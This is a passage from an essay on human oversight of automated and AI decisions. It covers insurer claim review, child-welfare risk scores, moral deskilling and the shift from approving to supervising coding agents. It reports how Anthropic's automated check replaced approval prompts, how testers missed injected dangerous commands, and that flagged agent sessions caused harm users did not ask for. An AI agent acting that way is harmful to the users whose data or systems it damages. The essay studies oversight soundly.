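| Who selected the candidates | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| The system alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| The recruiter alone, after skipping the recommendations | 0.81 |
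| The recruiter, after examining the recommendations | 0.85 |
| of these, candidates from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| of these, candidates from the recruiter's own later search | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters who used the system's recommendations did better on this measure than either the system alone or recruiters who worked without it.

The comparison has a weakness, which is that recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The system's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters examined them and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for those where they did not. So the two sets of vacancies already differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter had done anything, and the advantage of the combination over recruiters alone is only 0.04.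 Much of it may come from the kind of job. (Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data.)

The improvement over the system alone is larger and harder to dismiss. It is unclear whether it reflects moral judgement, because the portal hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, consciously or not. Recruiters may also simply understand the vacancies better than the system does, and so find good candidates, many of them women, whom it ranks too low.

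The ratio seems to have depended on how much attention recruiters gave to candidates. When recruiters used the recommendations, it was 0.73 among the candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. It also varied considerably from month to month. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers consider a plausible cause but did not test.

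A good system may itself make professionals less attentive. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 dissertation by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who found signs of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones.

### Review in 1.2 seconds

Professionals may also approve decisions when conditions make judgement impossible. In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, on a claims system at the health insurer Cigna. The system, PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks whether a treatment matches the patient's diagnosis. According to a summary of the report in Becker's Payer Issues, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, the system allowed Cigna's doctors to deny claims without opening the patient's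 file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. In two months of 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, which is about two and a half weeks' work for one person.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company added that the process covers common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

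Patients sued Cigna, and according to Courthouse News, a federal judge in California let some of them pursue the claim that it had failed in its duty to have a medical director evaluate whether treatment was necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed their claims for denied benefits because they had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. He decided only whether the case could proceed. It was still open in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to extend deadlines.

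If the reporting is accurate, automation bias does not explain what the doctors did. They had no file in front of them, so they could not have weighed the evidence in it and trusted the machine too much. Cigna says the process involves no AI. If that is true, the case is more instructive, because it would mean that an organisation can make a doctor's approval meaningless with ordinary software.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word for passing off such approvals as oversight. It means claiming human involvement that has no effect on the decisions, much as greenwashing means claiming environmental benefits that do not exist. They blame the metaphor of the loop for some of this. A person kept "in the loop" by a colleague receives information and is not expected to act, whereas an operator in a control loop gives instructions that change what the machine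 does. A company can say that a person is in the loop when she only receives information, and let its customers assume that she controls something. The company may also have a legal motive, because some rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing".

Wilson and colleagues advise readers to suspect humanwashing wherever the person has no evident effect. This test can mislead, because a reviewer who reads every file and agrees with an excellent system will also seem to have no effect. Whether her review is real depends on what she would have done if the recommendation had been wrong. Organisations can rarely observe that, but a software fault in Pennsylvania once made it possible.

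### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool that estimates risk. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into a score from 1 to 20. If it scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

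The county later discovered that a fault had given the model some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. They recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and the recalculated scores.

The workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, which they would not have done if they had followed the tool blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the strictest warning, whatever score the screen showed. The results of the investigations tended to support the workers' decisions.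 When a displayed score of 11 to 15 had been too low, investigators offered services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15 per cent for other reports in that range.

The workers were less successful when the tool exaggerated the risk. They investigated 66 per cent of reports that carried the strictest warning, and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. Scores that were too high but below the top range made little difference to their decisions.

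Many of the errors were small, and some of the mismatch arose because officials had updated the records after the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates affected the scores less than the fault did. The workers may not have realised that a score was wrong. They had listened to the caller, and may have given more weight to a frightening account than to a moderate score. That is enough for oversight, because the child gets a visit whether or not the worker notices the error.

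A later field experiment shows that this kind of use can help children. For *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills worked with a child-protection agency in Colorado, where teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly chose the households for which the team could see a risk score. The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, so the results did not depend on the agency's opinion of its own decisions.

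Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, a small difference that was only just statistically significant. The agency investigated about the same share of families in both groups, so the benefit seems to have come from investigating different families.

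The teams achieved this without obeying the score. They investigated more of the children who were coming to harm, but not more of those with high scores. The model used a family's history with the authorities but not the new allegation, which a team member read aloud before anyone looked at the score. The teams' notes suggest that having the score led them to talk more about who lived in the household and what had changed there. Grimon and Mills think this helped the teams ask whether a visit would benefit the child, which is a different question from how risky the family is.

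This is close to what we would expect if computation and human judgement complement each other. The system summarised a long record, and people spent the time they had on the part that needed judgement. When teams could see the score, they also investigated low-scoring Black children less often than when they could not, and at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. However, only 4 per cent of the children in the trial were Black.

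For legal and practical reasons, the agency could not include a third group in which the score decided alone. The trial therefore shows only augmentation, meaning that teams did better with the score than without it. Simulations suggest that the teams also did better than the score would have done alone. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which combinations did well if the people had an advantage of their own.

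### Conditions under which overrides help

In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and two colleagues list four conditions for real oversight in medicine: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The failures described above mostly involved the lack of one of these conditions. The physicians listening to heart sounds did not know that their system had deteriorated, and the Cigna doctors, if the reporting is right, had no time to assess the output.

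But the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment seem to have met all four conditions. They knew that the generic AI discriminated, had the final say, and were free to choose the other applicant. They still moved towards its preferences, which suggests that the list of conditions is incomplete.

Among other things, they lacked information beyond what the AI had. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, had heard the call and could look up the raw records behind the score, and the Colorado teams knew the allegation. A person who has only the system's inputs can disagree with it, but she has little basis for doing so except her own preferences.

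The employer's attitude also differed. Managers in Colorado trained their staff with examples in which following the score would be wrong, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history, so a worker who departed from the score was doing what her employer wanted. The thirteen interviewees from the European experiment were unwilling to challenge their employers and did not know when they would want an override. Workers can override a score even when it takes some effort. In Allegheny, they needed a supervisor's permission to decline to investigate certain reports, and they still declined about a third of them.

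De-Arteaga and colleagues think experience mattered too, because the Allegheny workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. People who start the job after its introduction may not manage as well. In Colorado, workers made decisions in teams that had to be unanimous, and the score reduced disparities between groups of children more when the teams were larger.

None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so how much each one contributes is uncertain. The evidence is strongest for independent information and an employer who wants it used, because these distinguish the child-welfare offices from the European experiment, where people had both authority and a warning. The physician reviewing the stroke patient's case has the nursing notes, which contain something the system did not count. She may well use her moral judgement if the insurer gives her time to read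 them and treats a well-founded approval as good work, but she would probably sign the refusal if she had two hundred requests a day and a manager who counted approvals.

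## What changes when a person supervises instead of approving

An insurer whose reviewer has too many requests to read could hire more reviewers. It could also move her from being "in the loop", where she signs every decision, to being "on the loop", where the system sends out its own decisions and she watches for the ones that need changing.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the two arrangements by what causes a decision, comparing the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The process runs even if nobody touches the switch, so a supervisor's inaction is hard to interpret. The reviewer may have read the stroke patient's file and let the refusal stand, which is a judgement, though perhaps a bad one, or she may never have opened the file and so made no judgement at all. The patient gets the same letter in both cases, and the insurer's records may not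 show which happened.

### Why organisations make the move

Careful approval is expensive. If the insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and wants a reviewer to spend six minutes on each, it needs 13 reviewers working eight hours a day. Approval is also slow, because a patient whose treatment the system would have approved at once has to wait for a reviewer to sign off.

The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out long series of actions such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Some coding agents have asked a person to approve each action, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in calling such approval "impossible by construction". But a person who has to answer a hundred prompts in an afternoon gains little from having an agent.

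Software development shows the effect of volume best, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools keep records. A programmer usually submits a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

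The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while people still approved about half without comment.

Because volume grew, the change was larger than these percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people had not become lazy.

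The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They warn that a company with unlimited budgets for AI tools is not typical, and that this measure misses many defects. The measure would probably also miss a change that treated some customers unfairly, since programmers mostly undo changes that break something.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker pattern in public AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once,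 the review rate fell below 30 per cent, from only about 50 per cent before such agents were in use.

Growing trust is another reason for moving from approval to supervision. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields such as telecommunications, banking and defence. Nearly all said a person in the loop was the current default, and many expected a shift towards supervision. A consultant on underwater vehicles said that people should be in the loop at the start, and that companies could "incrementally release the human" as they gained confidence. But a retail bank required a person in the loop for every AI system, and a defence architect said that national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology could do. The researchers chose the practitioners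 for variety, so the interviews cannot show how common each view is.

Some of the practitioners trusted a system because its results had been acceptable so far. Bosch and colleagues point out that this works well when people learn quickly about bad results, but badly when failures go unnoticed. An insurer often doesn't notice an unfair refusal. If the stroke patient goes home and does not appeal, the insurer sees a closed case and a lower bill, and may trust the system more.

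### How users of a coding agent supervise it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows individual users moving from approving actions to supervising. The company studied its own coding agent, Claude Code, which at that time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

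Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, because a user who approves every step seldom needs to interrupt. But the company acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and that its default settings steered beginners towards approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the data less favourably, saying that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. They still left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted,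 and nobody knows how many of those turns they were watching. Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Software accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for other companies, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. One of the more autonomous uses was in finance, where agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic used its own model to rate groups of actions from 1 to 10, and these trades averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. The company could not tell whether the trades were real. Even if they were, trading differs from the reviewer's work because the owner of the account chose to use the agent and soon sees whether it has lost money. The stroke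 patient did not choose the insurer's system and may never learn what it overlooked.

In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Users had been approving 97 per cent of the prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

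Anthropic was testing its own product, and people working in an artificial environment may care less about damage than they would in their own projects. The company also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The sessions were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

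These results count against approval as most people practise it, but they don't show that people have nothing to contribute. Users rejected only 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Plans may need changing more often than single actions do. People may also think harder when they have fewer and larger decisions to make, as supervision is meant to allow.

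### A thousand requests in one day

Suppose the reviewer has 480 minutes for 1,000 requests. The system has decided all of them, and in 20 cases it has missed a moral problem like the one in the stroke patient's home. If the reviewer has to approve every decision, she has about 29 seconds for each. She corrects a fifth of the 20 problem cases, or 4.

Now suppose that the system acts by itself but escalates 80 requests to her, including 10 of the 20 problem cases. She has six minutes for each request, which is enough time to open the nursing notes and occasionally telephone the hospital. She corrects 70 per cent of the problem cases that reach her, or 7, but never sees the other 10.

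| Arrangement | Requests she sees | Time for each | Problem cases among them | Share she corrects | Problems corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She approves everything | 1,000 | 29 seconds | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| The system escalates 80 | 80 | 6 minutes | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| She looks at 80 at random | 80 | 6 minutes | 1.6 | 70% | about 1 |
| The system escalates 240 | 240 | 2 minutes | 15 | 40% | 6 |

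All of these numbers are invented. Supervision beats approval in this example because she spends her time on requests that are more likely to need it. If she reviewed a random sample of 80 instead, she would have just as much time for each request but would correct only about one problem a day.

To correct more than 4, she needs at least 6 of the 20 problem cases among her 80 requests. A random sample would contain 1.6 on average, so the system has to be nearly four times as good as chance at finding moral problems. Escalating more requests does not necessarily help. In the last row, five more problem cases reach her, but she is so rushed that she corrects one fewer.

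The comparison also depends on how many problems she corrects when she has to approve every decision. If the insurer put the line about the husband at the top of her screen, she might correct 40 per cent of them even in 29 seconds. That would be 8 corrections, more than she would make as a supervisor. The table doesn't count good decisions that she wrongly overturns, which could happen under either arrangement.

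In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25 per cent of the programmers surveyed used AI to decide which changes to concentrate on, and 13 per cent used it to decide which pull requests to concentrate on. Programmers can judge such a ranking by whether it leads them to bugs, but the reviewer needs one that leads her to unfair refusals.

### Why a moral problem may not set off an alarm

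A system usually escalates a case because its estimate is uncertain or the case is unusual. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* describes how Cognizant, an IT services company, is moving more of its internal agents from approval to supervision as it comes to trust them. The company's system can flag a transaction that is out of scope or out of context, and one agent often checks another's work. Cognizant also has agents that need a person's approval for some transactions for legal, regulatory or ethical reasons, but somebody has to identify those transactions beforehand.

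An alarm for uncertainty would probably flag the stroke patient's case, but only because her expected gain happens to be close to the threshold. A second patient might have had a stroke so severe that she is unlikely to walk again wherever she is treated. The clinic would improve her chances by less than one point, so the system refuses her request with high confidence, and its prediction is correct. But she will need more lifting than the first patient, and her husband is just as confused. Her case is morally more serious, yet the alarm is less likely to flag it.

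An alarm for unusual cases compares each request with earlier ones, so it tends to miss unfairness that is common. It would tend to miss a woman in her seventies who lives with an ailing husband, because she is an ordinary patient on a stroke ward. The hospital algorithm put Black patients at a disadvantage by using cost as a measure of need, but individually those patients may not have looked unusual either.

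If moral problems are unrelated to what triggers the alarm, the 80 escalated requests will contain about 1.6 of them, the same as a random sample of 80. The reviewer would then correct about one problem a day, and would do better to go back to signing everything. If the problems are concentrated among refusals the system made with high confidence, the alarm is worse than chance. It could also be better than chance, because patients with several illnesses are harder to predict and may well have more complicated lives at home. The insurer could find out which is true only by examining requests that the system did not escalate.

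Records from Claude Code give some idea of what triggers alarms in practice. According to Anthropic's February study, the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent) or to clarify a request (13 per cent). People most often interrupted it to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Neither list of common reasons includes an ethical one. An AI model compiled the lists, and they are not exhaustive. Most programming tasks may also raise few ethical questions, so the absence is weak evidence about other professions. Still, people who learn to supervise agents in this setting get little practice looking for moral problems.

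*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a more serious case, in which an Indian ration shop refused somebody food because of Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. It argues that the system did not reflect the country's constitutional commitment to food. Such a system can fail to match a fingerprint worn down by years of manual work. When that happens, there is no technical reason for the software to alert a person, because a routine check has finished with a clear result.

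An alarm can also be based on a definition written beforehand, instead of on uncertainty or unusual cases. Claude Code's automated check looks for kinds of harm that engineers have defined, such as destroying data or sending it outside the user's own systems, and it did far better than people in the company's experiment. The insurer could likewise define "a carer who is too ill to lift the patient" as a reason to escalate. Xu claims that supervision also combines human ethics with computing power, and extends the idea of the loop to a system's design, deployment and governance. On that view, whoever writes the insurer's definition contributes moral judgement to every request that it catches. But the definition would miss cases that its author had not thought of, such as the husband who drinks.

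### Decisions that take effect before anyone objects

A supervisor often corrects a decision after it has taken effect, so it matters whether she can undo the consequences. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36 per cent of the designs in a public collection for agents that work in loops, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial or external, or affected software already in use. It argues that approval belongs at the irreversible step because people too readily trust a plan that looks plausible.

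Most of what agents do today seems easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. By that standard, a letter refusing treatment is irreversible as soon as the system sends it. The insurer can change the decision, but it may be unable to undo the effects of the refusal. If the letter goes out at 10:40 and the reviewer reaches it the following afternoon, the hospital may already have discharged the patient, the clinic may have given her bed to somebody else, and her husband may have tried to lift her.

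Waiting for approval can also do irreversible harm. A patient who spends two days in a hospital bed waiting for someone to sign her request loses two days of rehabilitation, when a system acting by itself could have approved her treatment immediately. Supervision therefore helps most where the system is usually right and delay is harmful. It is most dangerous where a wrong decision does damage within hours, which is a reason to treat refusals differently from approvals.

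### Losing contact with the patient

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that in some work the person's involvement is part of the task. She exercises judgement, manages relationships and interprets norms, while the AI system supplies analysis. This differs from checking a recommendation the system has already produced.

A reviewer who decides a request from the beginning might call the ward to ask how the husband is coping. A nurse might say that he got lost on his way to the hospital, so the reviewer would ask whether anyone else can help at home. She might learn that the couple would prefer a paid carer to three weeks apart. A supervisor who starts from a refusal only looks for a reason to change it, and if the screen shows none, she is unlikely to call anybody.

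*Metis AI* makes this argument against having a person approve the system's recommendations, so it does not favour approval over supervision. A reviewer with 29 seconds for each request does not telephone anyone either. In the invented example, supervision gives her time for real contact with some of the 80 patients whose requests reach her, but she no longer looks even briefly at the other 920.

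The selection may also change her idea of what the patients are like. If the system escalates requests when its medical estimate is uncertain, she will see many medically puzzling patients. She may conclude that difficult homes are rare, and therefore see no reason to ask the insurer for an alarm that would find them. Supervision would then weaken her judgement about the system as well as her influence on individual requests, even if she kept all her moral skill.

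*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) focuses on the person affected rather than the professional, and on whether that person can still understand, question and reshape the decision. By this measure, a patient gains little from a signature that took 29 seconds. She might gain more from a letter that gives the actual reason for the refusal and the phone number of somebody who can change the decision. Her call would bring the case to the reviewer even if the system had found nothing wrong with it. This works only if she is well enough to call or has somebody who will call for her.

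### Experiments that compare the two arrangements

In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements for ethical decisions. Participants worked with a human or AI expert. The expert either advised them, as it would a person in the loop, or made the decision itself, as it would under a supervisor.

Participants considered the human expert more morally trustworthy than the AI but less capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's. This suggests that they gave more weight to the AI's apparent capability than to their doubts about its ethics. A professional who has such doubts about a machine may therefore not watch it more closely.

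The experiment concerned trust, acceptance and responsibility. It found that people's greater acceptance of the AI occurred under both arrangements. This does not show that either arrangement produced better decisions, because accepting a decision is a mistake only if the decision is bad.

A later experiment on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, used a pandemic as its setting. Participants received advice from a software agent, assigned it tasks or left the triage to it. They felt more engaged, could exercise more control and complied better with ethical guidelines when they received advice or assigned tasks. When the agent worked autonomously, they reported a lower moral load, but the accompanying drop in engagement and compliance suggests that they had partly stopped treating the decisions as their own. A lower load could otherwise be a benefit, since a less distressed doctor may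 think more clearly about the decisions that remain hers.

This is evidence against supervision, at least compared with arrangements that actively involve people. But it does not settle what an insurer should do when its reviewer has 29 seconds for each request, because at that speed she may be no more engaged when approving than when supervising.

*Algorithms as partners in crime* reports online experiments in which either a machine could correct a person's decisions or a person could correct a machine's. People who could correct the machine took advantage of its bad decisions instead. The paper therefore favours letting people decide and machines correct them, which is the reverse of a person supervising a machine.

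The reviewer has less to gain from a bad decision than someone who profits from it directly, since she does not keep the money the insurer saves. But suppose the insurer pays her a bonus for keeping costs down. When she is in the loop, she has to sign the decision to refuse the stroke patient to earn that bonus, whereas when she is on the loop, she only has to let the decision stand.

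## Whether professionals keep moral skills they seldom use

The reviewer learned to judge requests through years of practice, in which she read whole records, telephoned wards and defended her decisions to colleagues. As a supervisor she does less of this, but the insurer still relies on her to recognise an unfair refusal when one reaches her.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers often automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable, but then leave the operators whatever they could not automate. This usually includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

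Taking over from an automatic process requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct herself. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has been watching the process run automatically may have become a beginner again. But she has to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant normally.

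Bainbridge also pointed out that people remember best what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She doubted that people would remember much from classroom teaching without practice. She mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose the insurer improves its system until it makes only one unfair refusal a month. Patients are much better off, but the reviewer faces that one refusal with almost no recent practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault,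 she thought training should teach general problem-solving strategies.

### Vallor's argument about moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, makes a similar argument about *moral deskilling*, the loss of skill in moral judgement through lack of practice. She starts from the idea of practical wisdom in virtue ethics. People become honest by practising telling the truth, at first with guidance from an honest person, until they can judge for themselves whom to tell, when and how. This skill is not enough for virtue, because a person may know what compassion requires and not do it. But someone who lacks the skill will often fail to act well even with the best intentions.

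Vallor holds that people acquire such expertise by making the same sort of decision many times, learning from their mistakes and being corrected by people who are already good at it. A soldier who can only veto an autonomous weapon's choices gets much less of this practice than one who makes the choices, especially as the supervising soldier may have hundreds of machines to watch and a fraction of a second for each veto. Vallor argues that supervisors need expertise in making a decision before they are fit to overrule it, and asks where they would gain it once people no longer make such decisions. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, repeats the argument and expects military personnel to lose this expertise gradually, as they grow lax.

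Vallor thinks moral skills are valuable in themselves, so she would regret losing them even if machines decided as well as people or better. A patient might care only about getting the right treatment. If the complementarity argument is correct, she gets that treatment only because the reviewer's moral judgement corrects the system, so losing those skills would harm the patient too.

Vallor gives stronger reasons to think that people need practice to learn moral skills than to think that they lose those skills without it. She quotes Aristotle's view that virtuous actions proceed from "a firm and unchangeable character". If he is right, a compassionate reviewer will not become callous just because she makes fewer decisions, though she might become slower to see what compassion requires in a particular household. Bainbridge's examples of fading skills are about controlling an industrial plant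 and remembering how it works, so they don't show whether moral perception fades in the same way.

Another difficulty is that the reviewer may have had little practice to lose. If she was signing a request every thirty seconds, she was hardly exercising moral judgement, and she seldom learned whether a refusal had been fair. Vallor acknowledges that organisations can cause moral deskilling without new technology, by making people follow templates and decision trees. She says that whether a given technology causes deskilling is an empirical question.

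### Whether professionals learn moral skill at work

Sigurd Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disputes the first step of Vallor's argument. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues that this step works only if military virtue is unlike any other virtue, so that soldiers can acquire it only in war. If courage in battle is a form of ordinary courage, soldiers already have much of what they need before they go to war. Hovd adds that most modern soldiers experience too little war to form habits from it. He also points out that civilians could hardly oversee an army if only soldiers could understand military virtue.

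Hovd's main example, which Vallor herself admires, is the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. In March 1968, while American soldiers were murdering unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, Thompson landed between the advancing troops and the people fleeing from them. Hovd notes that Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them, and that he had been a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd thinks someone with this background might well be able to supervise autonomous weapons responsibly.

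One man's biography cannot show which of his experiences made the difference. Still, Hovd's objection is plausible for much of the reviewer's moral judgement. The reviewer may understand what it means to lift a paralysed adult because she once nursed her father, and she will keep that understanding whatever changes at the insurer.

The reviewer probably learned where to look through her work. An outsider with the same sympathy might not know that "lives with husband" in a record can describe very different situations, or that nurses often write down what doctors leave out. Hovd accepts that people may need to learn new practical skills to apply their character in a new setting. The reviewer relies heavily on such skills to notice problems, so without practice she could become worse at finding the husband's dementia while remaining just as willing to act on it.

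Hovd thinks technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do. If the insurer abolished the telephone calls to hospital wards, for example, its reviewers would be as compassionate as before but would have fewer ways to act on their compassion.

### Whether freed time could improve moral skill

Automation can also make people better at moral judgement, an effect called *moral upskilling*. Vallor notes that computers have freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She suggests that AI could draw soldiers' attention to morally important features of a battlefield, or show them how well their habits match the standards of their profession.

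A supervisor with fewer requests could spend more time on the hard ones. In the earlier invented example, escalation cut the problem cases that reached the reviewer from 20 to 10 a day, but gave her minutes instead of seconds for each. Over 220 working days, she would have time to think about 2,200 problem cases, which is probably better practice than hardly reading 4,400. If the system's escalations were no better than chance, she would see only about 350 problem cases.

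The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. If the system escalates every request that fits the insurer's definition of a carer too ill to help, the reviewer gets plenty of practice in weighing a carer's illness against the cost of the clinic, but very little in noticing that a carer is ill. She still has to notice any problem the definition does not cover. Bainbridge's irony would then apply to moral skill, because the better the insurer's definitions became, the less practice she would have in noticing the problems they leave out.

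Handling easy cases may also help professionals judge difficult ones. Bainbridge observed that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. A reviewer who regularly reads ordinary records knows what an ordinary home looks like, which helps her recognise an unusual one. Her employer may also fill the time that automation frees with more work. An opinion article in Business Today by a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India warns that a team that used to review 50 decisions a day may soon face 500.

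### The colonoscopy study

The closest evidence on fading skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how endoscopists who regularly used AI performed without it.

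*AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, by Reiss, describes a study of four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI for routine use in late 2021 and then performed colonoscopies with or without it at random. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction.

HMP Global Learning Network reports that endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a statistical model that also included the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced.

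The study was observational. The researchers stressed this limitation and called for more research, according to a press release published by Scimex. They did not randomly assign some endoscopists to work without AI throughout, so a heavier workload or a difference in the patients' health could explain part of the fall.

The detection rate also doesn't show whether endoscopists lost skill or paid less attention. Endoscopists used to a machine that points out growths may look less carefully when it is off, even if they could still find the growths by trying. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the results and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. The change appeared within months, and attention may be easier to restore than skill.

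Looking for a small growth in a bowel somewhat resembles looking for one important line in a long record, and the reviewer could become less alert in the same way. However, the endoscopist can switch the AI back on, and according to Scimex, many trials have found that AI increases detection while it is in use. The insurer's system has never checked records for husbands with dementia, so the reviewer has no similar help in finding them.

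### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer".

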